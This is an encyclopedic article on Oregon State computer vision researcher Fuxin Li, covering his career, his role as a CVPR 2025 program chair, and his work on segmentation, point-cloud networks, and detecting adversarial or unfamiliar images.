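# Fuxin Li: Career and Research in Computer Vision

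## Career and collaborators

Fuxin Li is a computer scientist at Oregon State University who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with interpreting images and 3D measurements. He became a full professor in the university's School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science on 16 September 2026. Li says he currently focuses on learning from 3D points, robot perception, 3D world models, explainable deep learning and uncertainty estimation. According to his Oregon State faculty profile, he has published more than 90 papers, mostly in computer vision and machine learning.

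Fuxin is his given name and Li his family name. In 2019 he began publishing as "Li Fuxin", with the family name first, but he says he has not been "disciplined enough" about this with all his collaborators, so newer papers may list him as either "Fuxin Li" or "Li Fuxin".

### Basic ideas

Nearly all of Li's recent work concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted using example data. A convolutional neural network (CNN) recognises what is in an image by passing small learned filters over it in successive layers. Filters in the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these responses into textures, parts and objects. Because the same filter slides over the whole image, a cat in the corner produces much the same responses as a cat in the middle.

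A transformer relates all parts of its input, which for an image are usually small square patches, through learned attention weights. CNNs and transformers both compute weighted sums over other positions, but the weight on a neighbour in a CNN depends only on its relative position, while in a transformer it depends on what the two patches contain and so changes from image to image. Some of Li's designs combine the two approaches. *PointConvFormer*, by Wu, Li and Shan, starts with filters that depend on relative position and uses attention to adjust them.

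Semantic segmentation gives every pixel or 3D point a category label, such as "chair" or "floor". It is a finer task than naming the main object in a picture because the network must get the outline right as well as the category.

Much of Li's work on 3D vision is about what to use in place of ordinary image filters on point clouds, which are unordered sets of 3D points like those produced by laser scanners and depth cameras. An image filter slides along a photograph's regular grid of pixels and always finds its neighbours in the same places. It can't do this on a scan because the points have no fixed grid and lie close together on some surfaces and far apart on others, with empty space between.

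The other two ideas concern trust. A confidence estimate is a measure of how far a prediction should be trusted. When the estimates are good, about nine in ten predictions given 90% confidence are right. Networks' estimates can be much less reliable than that, and a network may give a high score to an image unlike anything in its training data. An attribution map, or heatmap, marks which parts of an image most affected a network's prediction. It can show that a correct prediction relied on the wrong part of the image.

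### Education and early posts

Li earned a bachelor's degree in engineering from Zhejiang University in 2001 and a PhD from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2009. Jue Wang advised his dissertation on Euclidean metric learning. Metric learning fits a distance measure to data so that items of the same kind are close together and items of different kinds are far apart.

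Li moved from Beijing to the University of Bonn, where he was a research scientist in Cristian Sminchisescu's group. He was on the team that won the segmentation contest of PASCAL VOC, a public benchmark for object recognition, each year from 2009 to 2012. His main co-authors from this period are Sminchisescu and João Carreira, and he and Carreira are equal first authors on one of the papers.

Li then spent several years at Georgia Tech, first as a postdoctoral researcher under Guy Lebanon and then as a research scientist working with James M. Rehg. His collaboration with Bonn continued after the move, or at least overlapped with it, since he lists a paper he wrote with Carreira, Lebanon and Sminchisescu. Rehg co-wrote at least two other papers with him. Chanho Kim, first author on one of these, has continued to publish with Li and now holds a research faculty post at Oregon State.

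Li moved from Georgia Tech to Oregon State between February and November 2015, according to announcements for two seminars he gave at Oregon State. He was still a research scientist at Georgia Tech when he presented *Detailed Visual Object Recognition Guided by Segmentation* on 10 February. By then he was leading a project for the US National Science Foundation and had won a Microsoft research award and two awards for reviewing papers. He was an assistant professor at Oregon State when he presented *Regression Methods in Semantic Segmentation, Video Object Discovery and Tracking* on 16 November.

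It is unclear when Li worked at Apple or in what role. Oregon State University lists the company first among the places where he has held research positions but gives no title or dates, and Li omits it from the biography on his own website. The biography for the February 2015 talk mentions Bonn and Georgia Tech but not Apple, which is consistent with his having worked there later but doesn't establish it. Apple's catalogue of papers, *Machine Learning Research*, includes two from 2023 with Li as an author, PointConvFormer and AutoFocusFormer, and describes the first as a collaboration with Oregon State. Neither paper establishes his dates or role at Apple.

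### Oregon State

Li won the NSF's CAREER award, a grant for promising junior faculty, in 2018 and an Amazon Research Award in 2019. A paper from his group was a runner-up for the best student paper prize at the field's main conference in 2024. He was an associate professor in January 2026, when Oregon State University published *Seeing beyond the image*, a profile of his research. The university's *2026* (2026) lists him among 45 faculty members promoted to full professor. The list also includes Xiaoli Fern, a machine learning researcher who has written a paper with Li.

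He heads the Deep Machine Vision research group, part of DRAIL, a robotics laboratory working on humanoid robots. Much of the direction of his research comes from the needs of these robots. For example, a robot picking up a box sees only one side, so it has to estimate the shape of the rest and predict how the box will move when pushed. His group works on both problems. An Oregon State University article also reports work with Adobe on 3D rendering and says that Li was considering a startup. The article describes him as one of the world's leading experts on point clouds, but it was written to attract industrial partners, so this description may be promotional.

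Li has published with Kim, Stefan Lee and Sinisa Todorovic, the three other faculty members Oregon State University lists under *Computer Vision*. His most important colleague outside that list is probably Alan Fern, a professor of computer science who co-authored Li's work on explaining networks and a later robotics paper about rearranging boxes from instructions in ordinary language. The two also build robotic systems that pick up, move and place objects, with support from a large NSF robotics award.

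The background to their work on explanation is Explainable Artificial Intelligence, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded at several American universities. Oregon State University announced a four-year, $6.5 million grant to eight of its computer science professors, with Fern as principal investigator. A later account, *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, puts the grant at $7.1 million, dates the start to 2017 and adds that DARPA extended the funding by a year. The aim was to explain a network's output in a form a person could check, ideally in sentences and pictures.

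Much of the project used games. Fern's team built Tug of War, a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which two AI players send out forces to destroy each other's bases. People watched replays, which they could pause, and saw which moves a player had evaluated, what outcome it had predicted for each and what then happened. A large gap between prediction and outcome pointed to a fault. Some participants found many faults when exploring freely, while others found few. When the researchers had them follow an after-action review, a fixed procedure the military uses to go over a mission, participants found far more faults and did so more consistently. Fern concluded that good tools are "only part of the story".

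According to Oregon State University, Li's contribution was on the vision side. He developed an explanation algorithm and applied it to a network trained to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The network relied partly on a large letter "R" that labels the right side of the image. "With a black-box network, you'd never know that was the case," Li said. This slightly overstates the point, because testing the network on X-rays without the letter might also have exposed the problem, though someone would first have had to suspect the letter. A single case also can't show how often such a method finds or misses faults of this kind.

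Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, belongs to the same school at Oregon State as Li, but the only evidence that they work closely together is an acknowledgement in a 2024 paper. Dietterich is not among the co-authors listed on Li's website, and neither of the university's accounts of the DARPA project mentions him. He could still have been a member of the project, since those accounts name only Fern, Li and Margaret Burnett out of a team of eight.

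### Program chair of CVPR 2025

Li's most visible service to the field was as a program chair of the 2025 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), its flagship meeting. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and program chairs run the peer review and make the final decisions on which papers to accept. CVPR's *Organizers* lists Li as one of six program chairs, with Phillip Isola, Hedvig Kjellström, Vincent Lepetit, Hao Su and Siyu Tang. Sminchisescu, Li's former group leader in Bonn, was one of the three general chairs.

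The six faced submissions that were growing faster than the number of reviewers. CVPR's *Technical Program* (2025) records 13,008 submissions, 13% more than the year before, of which the conference accepted 2,872, or 22%. The 2024 conference had about 9,000 reviewers for more than 30,000 authors, and the 2025 organisers wrote of "deteriorating review quality".

Li counts 11 reforms and credits them to the organisers collectively. CVPR's announcement to authors listed seven changes. The central one required authors to review, with exceptions for people from other fields, parental leave and military service. Under another, the chairs could reject a reviewer's own submissions if that reviewer turned in a "highly irresponsible" review, such as a single sentence or text from a large language model. The organisers banned the use of language models to write reviews, but admitted that nobody could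 yet prove a model had written one. The chairs would instead judge whether the review was irresponsible. No author could submit more than 25 papers, and every author had to complete a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviewing, so that the chairs could match papers to reviewers and spot conflicts of interest. The chairs also planned to pass records of each reviewer's lateness and performance to the chairs of later conferences.

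The remaining change would have shown reviewers of the same paper one another's names after the decision. The chairs withdrew it because they feared that authors would find out who had rejected their papers. Besides the penalties, CVPR rewarded outstanding reviewers with a sign on their own conference posters identifying them as such.

The best available figures on whether the new reviewing rules worked come from the opening session, which Ramos summarised in *CVPR 2025 Insights #1* (2025), a post on a software company's blog. The conference had 12,593 reviewers, roughly 40% more than in 2024, and the share of reviews rated below expectations fell from 9% to 6%. The fall is encouraging, but several rules changed at once, so it can't be credited to any one of them, and the area chairs who rate reviews may have applied a different standard from the year before. The duty to review was also weaker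 than it looked because, as Ramos notes, authors could opt out without giving a reason. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) reports that CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted because an author had reviewed irresponsibly. Those rejections also penalised co-authors, including any who did their own reviews properly.

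Other conferences soon adopted the rules. ICCV, the International Conference on Computer Vision, announced all seven for its 2025 meeting, including the disclosure of names that CVPR had withdrawn, and added a rule allowing the chairs to reject the papers of any reviewer who missed the deadline. CVPR kept most of the rules in 2026. Its author guidelines retain the duty to review, the limit of 25 papers and the rule on profiles, while its reviewer instructions retain the penalties, the ban on language models and the sharing of data. Under the same instructions, reviewers of the same paper will learn each other's names after the decision. For 2026, ECCV, the European conference, has authors review, bans reviews written by language models and rejects the papers of irresponsible reviewers.

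CVPR's rule that all qualified authors must review was also adopted by ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main conferences on language processing. ACL Rolling Review had been trying to make large laboratories contribute their share of reviews, but its rules had grown too complicated for authors to follow. It switched to CVPR's simpler rule after talking to the CVPR chairs and simulating the effect on its own workload. Its penalty is milder, as offenders sit out a round of submissions, and its *Incentives 2026* continues it. The 2026 guidelines trace the expectation that authors should review to a motion that CVPR's governing community passed in 2022, which Li and his fellow 2025 chairs turned into an obligation.

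None of the changes was likely to stop the growth in papers, and it has continued. *CVPR 2026 fields 16000 paper submissions on technical advances in AI* (Robotics and Automation News, 2026) gives the 2026 total as 16,092 submissions, up 24% from the previous year.

The post also gave Li a view of where the field was heading. In CVPR's *Paper Trends* (2025), he highlighted the use of deep networks to reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs. This work took off in 2020 and had since moved on to Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small, soft-edged blobs. "So basically, computer vision and graphics are converging," he said. By then, his own group was also working on Gaussian splatting.

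## Benchmark results in image segmentation and 3D vision

Most of the evidence for Li's work on segmentation, first in photographs and later in 3D scans, comes from scores on public benchmarks. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between a predicted region and the true one divided by the area they cover together. If a dog covers 120 pixels of a photograph and a program marks 100 pixels as dog, 80 of them correctly, the two regions together cover 140 pixels, so the IoU is 80/140, or 57%. The score falls if the program misses part of the dog or includes some of the background. IoU is a much stricter measure than the share of pixels labelled correctly, which would be 94% in this example if the photograph had 1,000 pixels.

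Everingham, Eslami and colleagues review the PASCAL VOC contest, which they organised, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. Entrants labelled every pixel in a set of Flickr photographs as background or one of 20 kinds of object, such as a bus, cat or chair. The organisers kept the correct answers for the test photographs private and accepted one entry per method. They pooled the pixels from the whole test set to compute one intersection over union (IoU) for each category, so large objects counted for more than small ones. The final score was the average over the 21 categories, including background.

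### The Bonn method

Some of the best methods of the time classified each pixel from the small patch of image around it. The Bonn team instead looked for outlines of whole objects and then identified what was inside them. *Object Recognition by Sequential Figure-Ground Ranking* (Carreira, Li and Sminchisescu, 2011) gives the fullest account of the system.

The work began with an algorithm that Carreira and Sminchisescu had already developed, which proposes object outlines without using categories such as cat or bus. The algorithm treats one spot in the image as part of an object and parts of the image border as background, then finds the boundary between them with the lowest total penalty, where following a strong edge adds little. Repeating this with different spots and settings produced an average of 736 outlines per image for the 2010 contest. The best outline for each object had an average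 IoU of 0.74 with that object, so good candidates usually existed and the difficulty was picking them out.

A first filter ranked the outlines by how much they resembled objects of any kind and kept up to about 100. Accuracy peaked when around 110 were kept and fell slightly beyond that. A separate scoring function for each category then estimated how much each outline overlapped an object of that category. An outline around a whole cow should get a high cow score, and one around its head a moderate score.

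The team's main change from usual practice was to estimate overlap instead of training a classifier to answer yes or no. Carreira and colleagues tested the difference by changing only this step. On the 2010 validation images, estimating overlap scored 30.5%, while the best of several yes-or-no versions scored 26.2%. This comparison is better evidence for the idea than the contest results, because every contest entry differed from the others in many ways.

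In the last stage, the program took the highest-scoring outline, gathered the others that largely overlapped it, and added up their category scores pixel by pixel, giving more weight to those ranked higher. In one photograph of a cat, the top outline had the right label but included some background, while the next two followed the cat exactly but scored slightly higher as dogs. Combining them gave a well-shaped region labeled "cat". The program then set those outlines aside and repeated the process for the next object. This stage raised the validation score from 30.5% to 34.3%. Most of the gain came from improving the region and label of a single object, and about one point came from allowing several objects per image.

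The system won the 2009 contest with 36.3%, ahead of 34.5% for the next entry. It did well on aeroplanes (64.3%) and very badly on chairs (5.2%). In 2010 it was a joint winner with 39.7%. After the contest, the team added training images in which people had drawn only boxes around the objects, and the score rose to 43.8%. This gain was about as large as the gain from either of the two ideas above. The team had also adapted the overlap measure to suit the contest's scoring rule, and this change added about one point.

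Li describes the team, BONN-SVRSEGM, as the winner from 2009 to 2012, but in 2012 Bonn won only one of the two segmentation contests. In the contest restricted to the supplied training data, a team from Singapore won with 47.3% and Bonn's best entry came second with 47.0%. Bonn won the other, which allowed outside data, with 47.5%, but all three entries were its own. Both results came from an entry Li contributed to, which used a newer method that assembled outlines into complete tilings of the image. According to Everingham and colleagues, the 2012 winner was four points ahead of the 2011 winner, which puts the 2011 winning score at about 43%.

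### How deep networks replaced it

R-CNN, introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), was the first deep network to match the Bonn group's results, and it still used the group's outlines. It was added to a later Bonn system, which Li did not co-write, that described each outline using hand-designed measurements of edges and texture. R-CNN replaced these measurements with the responses of a CNN trained to classify photographs. It scored 47.9% on the 2011 test images against 47.6% for the original system, which R-CNN's developers called a likely tie. They had not yet adjusted the CNN to the new task, which left an obvious way to improve it.

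The outlines soon became unnecessary. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) converted the final layers of networks built to name the main object in a photograph, so that the networks produced a coarse grid of labels instead of a single label. Further layers enlarged this grid to the size of the image. Because the deep layers identify objects well but locate them poorly, connections from earlier layers supplied finer detail. The network scored 67.2% on the 2012 test images, almost 20 points above Bonn's winning score, and took a tenth of a second per image.

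Part of that gain came from first training the network on a very large collection of labelled photographs. The design also removed a weakness of the Bonn approach, in which later stages could not recover an object that the first stage had failed to outline. Training now adjusted the whole network together. The network also scored higher on a harder test with 59 categories, where an earlier version of the paper, *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014), reported 35.1% for the network and 18.1% for the later Bonn system.

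### PointConv

Li's group at Oregon State then worked on applying CNNs to point clouds. A 3 × 3 image filter has nine weights, one for each position in the square, so it has no weight for a scanned point 3.1 cm to the left of the centre and 0.4 cm up. Dividing the space into small cubes restores a grid, but most of the cubes are empty, and fine grids require a lot of memory and computation.

*PointConv* (Wu, Qi and Li, 2018) replaced the fixed list of weights with a small neural network that computes each neighbour's weight from its position relative to the central point, so it can handle neighbours at any position. Earlier researchers had also tried this, but *PointConv* added a correction for uneven density and, more importantly, a way to make the calculation small enough for large networks.

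The density correction is needed because scanners record some surfaces much more thickly than others. Suppose a point has three neighbours with brightness 10, 10 and 4, and the first two lie almost on top of each other. With equal weights the sum is 24, and one spot on the surface has counted twice. Halving the contribution of the two crowded points gives 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. PointConv estimates the density around each point and passes the estimate through another small network, which learns how strongly to correct for it. The full calculation is a weighted sum over the neighbours:

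output(p) = Σ S(δ) × W(δ) × F(p + δ)

p is the position of the central point, and δ is the offset from it to a neighbour. F is the neighbour's data from the scan or the previous layer, such as its colour. W is the computed weight, and S is the density correction. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the points, and the offsets stay the same if the whole scene moves. If the points form a regular grid, the same offsets recur everywhere, and PointConv becomes an ordinary image filter.

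The weights produced by W take up a lot of memory. Each point has many numbers, called channels, and W must produce a weight for every pair of input and output channels. With 64 of each, that makes 4,096 weights per neighbour. If each point has 32 neighbours, each cloud has 512 points and the computer processes 32 clouds at once, a single layer needs about 2.1 billion weights, which take up 8 GB at four bytes each. An earlier method of this kind had to use a very small network, which reduced its accuracy.

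Wu and colleagues avoided storing the weights by changing the order of the sums. The last step of the weight network multiplies intermediate numbers, 32 per neighbour in their example, by a table of coefficients that is the same for every point. Because ac + bc equals (a + b)c, PointConv can sum over the neighbours first and then apply the table once. Each point then needs 64 × 32 = 2,048 stored numbers instead of 131,072. Memory for the layer falls to 0.1255 GB, about 1/64 of the original, and the output is mathematically the same.

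On ScanNet, a benchmark of scanned rooms with a private test set, PointConv reached a mean IoU of 55.6% in 2018. The next best method in the comparison scored 43.8%, and PointNet++, an earlier network for point clouds, scored 33.9%. PointConv's lead was much smaller on a test of clean, computer-made shapes, where it classified 92.5% correctly, against 92.4% for a rival. The density correction raised its ScanNet score by only about one percentage point, and in most of the tests, using the raw density estimate without the extra network gave slightly worse results than no correction.

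To test whether PointConv behaves like an image filter, the team converted the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard classification test, into point clouds with one point per pixel. PointConv classified 93.19% correctly, compared with 93.60% for an image network of matching design and about 80% and 78% for two other point-cloud methods. This supports the claim of equivalence better than ScanNet could, because it was known in advance that an equivalent method should match the image network.

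### What the scores missed

Three years later, the group tested PointConv on data unlike its training data (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *The Devils in the Point Clouds*). Xingyi Li is the paper's first author and Fuxin Li its last. The group trained networks on rooms with 100,000 points each, then thinned out the validation rooms. PointConv uses a fixed number of nearest neighbours, so in a thinner cloud the neighbours are further away, at offsets that may never have appeared in the weight network's training data.

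The table gives mean IoU in per cent for four versions of a 16-layer network. The versions differ in the information the small network uses to compute weights.

| Information used | 100,000 points | 40,000 points | 20,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 61.7 | 53.4 | 34.6 | 17.8 |
| New descriptor | 63.3 | 59.7 | 55.0 | 44.7 |
| New descriptor and coordinates | 68.2 | 63.0 | 57.6 | 45.4 |
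| Surface directions and coordinates | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.8 | 50.9 |

With coordinates alone, cutting the number of points tenfold lowered the score from 61.7% to 17.8%, a drop the normal benchmark would not have revealed. This sensitivity matters in practice because laser scans become sparser with distance. The new descriptor consists of eight numbers, mostly angles and lengths, that describe how a neighbouring point and its surface are placed relative to the central point. All eight stay the same when the scene rotates, and five also stay the same when its scale changes. The descriptor retained most of the accuracy and, combined with the coordinates, gave the best score on full scans. On the sparsest scans, however, simply adding the direction each surface faces to the coordinates worked better, scoring 50.9%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from including surface information,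 whatever its form.

Xingyi Li and colleagues also qualified the CIFAR-10 result. When they trained on photographs of several sizes at once, PointConv did worse than an ordinary CNN, even at the original size. On handwritten digits twice as wide as any in training, standard PointConv recognised 19% and an ordinary CNN 26%. A version of PointConv with simpler weight functions and neighbours taken from within a fixed radius recognised 93%. Neither change helped on the 3D room scans.

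By then PointConv's own ScanNet test score had risen 11 points to 66.6%, with a 16-layer network instead of the original four layers. The basic operation had not changed, so a ranking of whole networks is a poor guide to which filter is best. The version with the new descriptor scored 67.6%, just behind the 68.4% of KPConv, a rival that ties its weights to fixed anchor points. On SemanticKITTI, a benchmark of laser scans from a moving car, the new version scored 59.6%, ahead of KPConv's 58.8%.

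These comparisons covered only methods that work directly on points. According to the study, networks that divide space into cubes and skip the empty ones performed best on dense scans in 2021. Those networks need enough points in each neighbourhood, so PointConv has more potential on sparse or uneven scans. All these figures are dated and don't show how the methods rank today.

### From labels to robots

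AutoFocusFormer, which Li's group developed with Apple, applied the point-cloud approach to ordinary photographs. Most vision networks shrink an image evenly as they process it, so a distant cyclist loses detail at the same rate as the sky. AutoFocusFormer learns which parts of the image to keep and treats them as irregularly spaced points. Oregon State University credits this work with significant gains in efficiency and robustness but gives no figures.

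The group has also moved from labelling scenes to reconstructing them. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as blobs, usually adjusting them repeatedly until the rendered views match the photographs. Long-LRM, a joint project with researchers at Adobe, produces the blobs in a single pass through a network that takes in a long sequence of images. Li says it reconstructs a large scene in one second. Fine detail was evidently a concern, since preserving it is one of the stated aims of the successor, Long-LRM++, which also renders its scenes in real time.

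Another project predicts how objects will move. It represents a scene as particles and learns their motion from real videos, without hand-written laws of physics. The system renders its prediction as an image, and training reduces the difference between that image and the video. This avoids measuring the true 3D path of every particle, which would be impractical for most real objects. Relying on images also limits what the system can learn, because a wrong prediction about the hidden side of an object may look right from the camera.

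The robotics work with Alan Fern uses these abilities and received an NSF award that was one of four of its kind nationwide. In the box-rearranging project, the system has to match the words of an instruction to 3D masks, the sets of points that make up particular boxes, and then plan a long series of moves. Finding those points is a segmentation problem, but average IoU is less useful here than on a benchmark, because a few mislabelled points on the edge of the box the robot is about to grip could matter more than hundreds on the floor.

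## Detecting when a network is likely to be wrong

A benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't show which individual predictions are wrong. Li has worked on detecting predictions that are likely to be wrong since his first years at Oregon State, initially with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The aim is to catch an error before a machine acts on it, whereas an attribution map can help explain an error that someone has already noticed.

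### The Future of Life Institute grant

The Future of Life Institute's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong* lists a recommended grant of $121,642 and places Li at Georgia Tech. By the time Kumar (2016) profiled him for the Institute in *AI Researcher Fuxin Li*, he had moved to Oregon State as an assistant professor. The grant was part of an AI safety programme funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Li's papers acknowledge Institute grants with numbers from 2015, 2016 and 2017, which could be separate awards or instalments of the same one.

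The project had two aims. The first was to explain why a trained network often does well on new images, even though it has enough adjustable weights to memorise its training images. Li proposed to look for the reason in the training procedure, including the number of images the network processes at each step. The second aim was to attach a confidence estimate to each prediction, based on how far a new image lies from the kind of data on which the network works well. According to Kumar, the group spent most of its first year on confidence estimates.

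Li explained why detecting likely errors matters in an interview with Marquart for *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (2017). He described a robot that mistakes a wall for an object, goes to fetch it and hits the wall. Researchers train most vision networks on stock photographs, which look very different from what a robot sees as it moves around. Li wanted the robot to recognise which of its predictions were doubtful, "so as not to act too aggressively". He added that "something weird may hit you", such as a deer jumping out, so the robot would also have to notice things that nobody had taught it to name.

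He described the goal as making deep learning "increasingly self-aware", meaning aware of which data it has seen and which it can handle. "Self-aware learning" is a technical name for methods that let a classifier output "I don't know", and it has nothing to do with consciousness.

Marquart also suggests that better confidence estimates might have helped in a May 2016 Tesla crash, in which the car's system failed to cope with a brightly lit truck across the road. "Unfamiliar input" would describe the truck better than the article's term, "adversarial example", because nobody had altered the scene to deceive the car. Li's group planned experiments on this kind of case, but its main paper from the project doesn't include any.

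All these remarks concern machines that misperceive their surroundings. Li is not known to have made any other public statement on AI risk or to have signed an open letter on the subject. The Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, lists him on its advisory board, but its page *Dr. Fuxin Li* gives only his biography and papers.

### Why a weak signal can look confident

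Networks attach a confidence percentage to each answer, but those percentages can be badly wrong on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. The project's main paper, *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Xin Li and Fuxin Li, 2016), proposes a way to detect them.

For their main tests, they made the altered images with an existing method. It starts with a photograph x and a wrong category y, then searches for the change r that minimises

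c × size(r) + loss(x + r, y)

The loss is low when the network puts the altered photograph in category y. The size of r is the total change to the pixels, and c controls how heavily that change counts. The network can give the wrong label, with more than 90% confidence, to an altered photograph that looks identical to the original.

That confidence comes from softmax, the last step in the network, which turns a raw score f for each category into a probability p:

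p(i) = exp(f(i)) / Σ exp(f(j))

Softmax's probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. Suppose a normal photograph scores 22 for "cat", 20 for "lynx" and far less for everything else. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 88%. An altered photograph might score only 12 for its top category, but if it scores 2 for each of the other 999, softmax gives the top category a probability of 96%.

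Li and Li found this pattern in VGG-16, a widely used CNN. Normal photographs had an average of about one category with a raw score above 20, while altered photographs had an average of 0.01 such categories. The alteration had weakened almost all of the network's responses, but the scores for competing categories had fallen even more than the score for the chosen one.

This suggested looking for the alteration inside the network instead of at its final output. The first attempt used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. At a late layer, altered images looked ordinary along the top two directions, but some were five or ten standard deviations from the average along some of the lowest-ranked ones. A classifier based on those low-ranked directions distinguished altered from normal images with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers abandoned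 it because those directions have almost no effect on the network's output, so an attacker who knew about the test could remove the traces and still fool the network.

### The detector

The final version of the detector uses the convolutional layers, where each filter produces a small image showing how strongly it responds at each position. The detector summarises the pixels of each image with six statistics: the minimum, the maximum, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and an average taken after principal component analysis. A layer with 64 filters therefore yields 384 numbers, whatever the size of the photograph.

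A chain of classifiers, one for each layer, examines these statistics. The first clears images that are plainly normal and passes the rest to the second, which also uses statistics from the next layer, and so on. The detector reports an image as altered only if no classifier clears it. In initial experiments on VGG-16, statistics from the first layer were enough to clear more than 80% of normal images without clearing any altered ones.

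Each stage of the chain removes some false alarms but also loses a few altered images. On AlexNet, an older and smaller CNN, Li and Li set each classifier to pass on about 97% of the altered images it received. Five such stages would keep 0.97⁵, or 86%, of them. If each stage also passed on half of the normal images, 3% of those would remain.

The researchers trained the detector on 2,000 altered and 45,000 normal images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested it on another 2,000 altered and 5,000 normal images, and kept the originals of the altered test images out of the training set.

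On AlexNet the detector was 83.4% accurate, compared with 79.0% for the best single layer. Its area under the curve was 90.7%, which is the chance that it rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is a less useful measure because it depends on the mix of images, and labeling every image in this test set normal would be 71% accurate. The detector's area under the curve was more than nine points higher than that of OpenMax, an earlier method for rejecting inputs that don't belong to any known category. On VGG-16 the detector's accuracy was about 90.7%, and the researchers suspected that the larger number of layers helped.

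They also tested the AlexNet detector on a type of altered image that was not in its training data. An evolutionary algorithm had produced these images, which AlexNet classified with high confidence although people could not recognise anything in them. Accuracy rose to 97.3%. The detector can therefore transfer to another method of attack, but this was an easy case, since Li and Li attribute the result to how unnatural the images look. An attacker who wants to escape notice would be more likely to use images that look normal. The researchers also used DeepFool, which makes small changes to ordinary photographs, against a newer network. The area under the curve stayed above 90%, but this time they had trained the detector on DeepFool images.

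Kumar reports an early figure from the Institute, an area under the curve above 96%, which is higher than the 90.7% in the paper's main AlexNet result. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because Kumar doesn't name the network or the test set. Kumar adds that the detector could catch 90% of altered images with false alarms on fewer than 10% of normal ones. Marquart calls the 96% "accuracy", but it is an area under the curve, so comparing it with the paper's 83.4% accuracy would be misleading.

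Li and Li expected the detector to be hard to evade. Many attacks follow gradients, which show how each small change to the pixels would affect the output, and Li and Li argued that the detector's statistics did not provide usable gradients. But they reported no tests against attacks designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested it on two smaller image sets and found it ineffective against a stronger attack. Li does not respond to their findings in the detector paper or in his 2018 and 2019 papers on related problems.

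The paper also tests a way to repair altered images once the detector has found them. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it raised top-5 accuracy from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for unaltered images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses. The blur works because the alteration brightens some pixels and darkens their neighbours, so averaging cancels much of it. A 5 × 5 blur did worse, at 68.0%, and an earlier method that crops the image around the object reached 82.6%.

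Li and his co-author called the experiment "overly simplistic" and did not offer the blur as a serious defence. They took the result as a sign that CNNs depend too much on tiny areas of an image. A person would hardly notice a change that disappears when nine pixels are averaged, but it could reverse the network's answer.

### When to abstain

A detector is useful only if something follows from its warning. Li and Li propose abstention, which lets the classifier decline to answer when an error would cost more than silence. Their rule is to predict if

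P(normal) × P(error) + P(adversarial) × e_q < e_a

and otherwise to abstain. The left side is the expected cost of answering. P(normal) is the probability that the image is normal, which the detector estimates, and P(adversarial) is the remainder. P(error) is the chance that the network is wrong about a normal image. The cost of answering on an adversarial image is e_q, and the cost of abstaining is e_a.

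Without better information, the researchers suggest setting e_q to the error rate of random guessing. With 1,000 categories that is 0.999. Suppose the network is wrong about 10% of normal images and abstaining costs 0.3. If the detector puts the probability that an image is normal at 0.95, the expected cost of answering is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.145

This is below 0.3, so the classifier should predict. If the probability is only 0.6, the cost is

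0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.999 = 0.46

and it should abstain. The two choices cost the same when the probability is about 0.78.

Under the same rule, the classifier should also abstain when the image is almost certainly normal but the network has a 40% chance of being wrong about it. At P(normal) = 0.95, the expected loss from answering is about 0.43. The decision depends heavily on e_a, which the designer has to choose. If e_a is too low, the classifier hardly ever answers. A robot that can safely stop and look again could use a lower value than a car in fast traffic, where stopping is dangerous.

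Li and Li tested the rule on 2,000 normal photographs and 2,000 DeepFool images, with a much larger penalty for answering on an altered image. A classifier that always answered was right slightly less than half the time, since half the images had been altered to fool it. Accuracy rose as it abstained more often, but every setting involved a trade-off between rejecting altered images and keeping normal ones. With a low penalty for abstaining, the classifier rejected every altered image but also many normal ones. A higher penalty made it keep more normal images but also accept some altered ones.

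### Unfamiliar images

Li's later work in this area deals mostly with unaltered images that differ from the training data, which is closer to his example of the deer. In open-set recognition, a classifier has to label objects from the categories it was trained on and reject everything else. The simplest method is to reject images with a low top softmax probability, but this fails when the network assigns a high probability to a wrong label.

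*Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) trains a classifier with generated examples of images outside its known categories. One network encodes a training photograph as a list of numbers, and a second network can redraw the photograph from them. The method adjusts these numbers, keeping them close to their original values, until an ordinary classifier no longer gives any known category a high score. The redrawn image should resemble a known object without being one. The researchers made 6,400 of these images and used them as examples of an extra "unknown" category when training a new classifier.

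Neal and colleagues tested their classifier on CIFAR-10, with six of its ten categories known and four unknown. The area under the curve was 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for the softmax method and 69.5% for OpenMax. The gain over OpenMax is tiny, and all three results are far from reliable detection. The classifier did much better on digits, and they concluded that natural photographs are considerably harder.

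Another approach is to compare the answers of several networks, called an ensemble. The more their answers differ, the more reason there is to doubt them. But ensembles work poorly when all their members make the same mistakes. Ratzlaff and Li (2019), in *HyperGAN*, trained one network to generate the weights of others, so that it could produce a hundred varied classifiers with little computation. Training included a penalty for producing the same weights every time.

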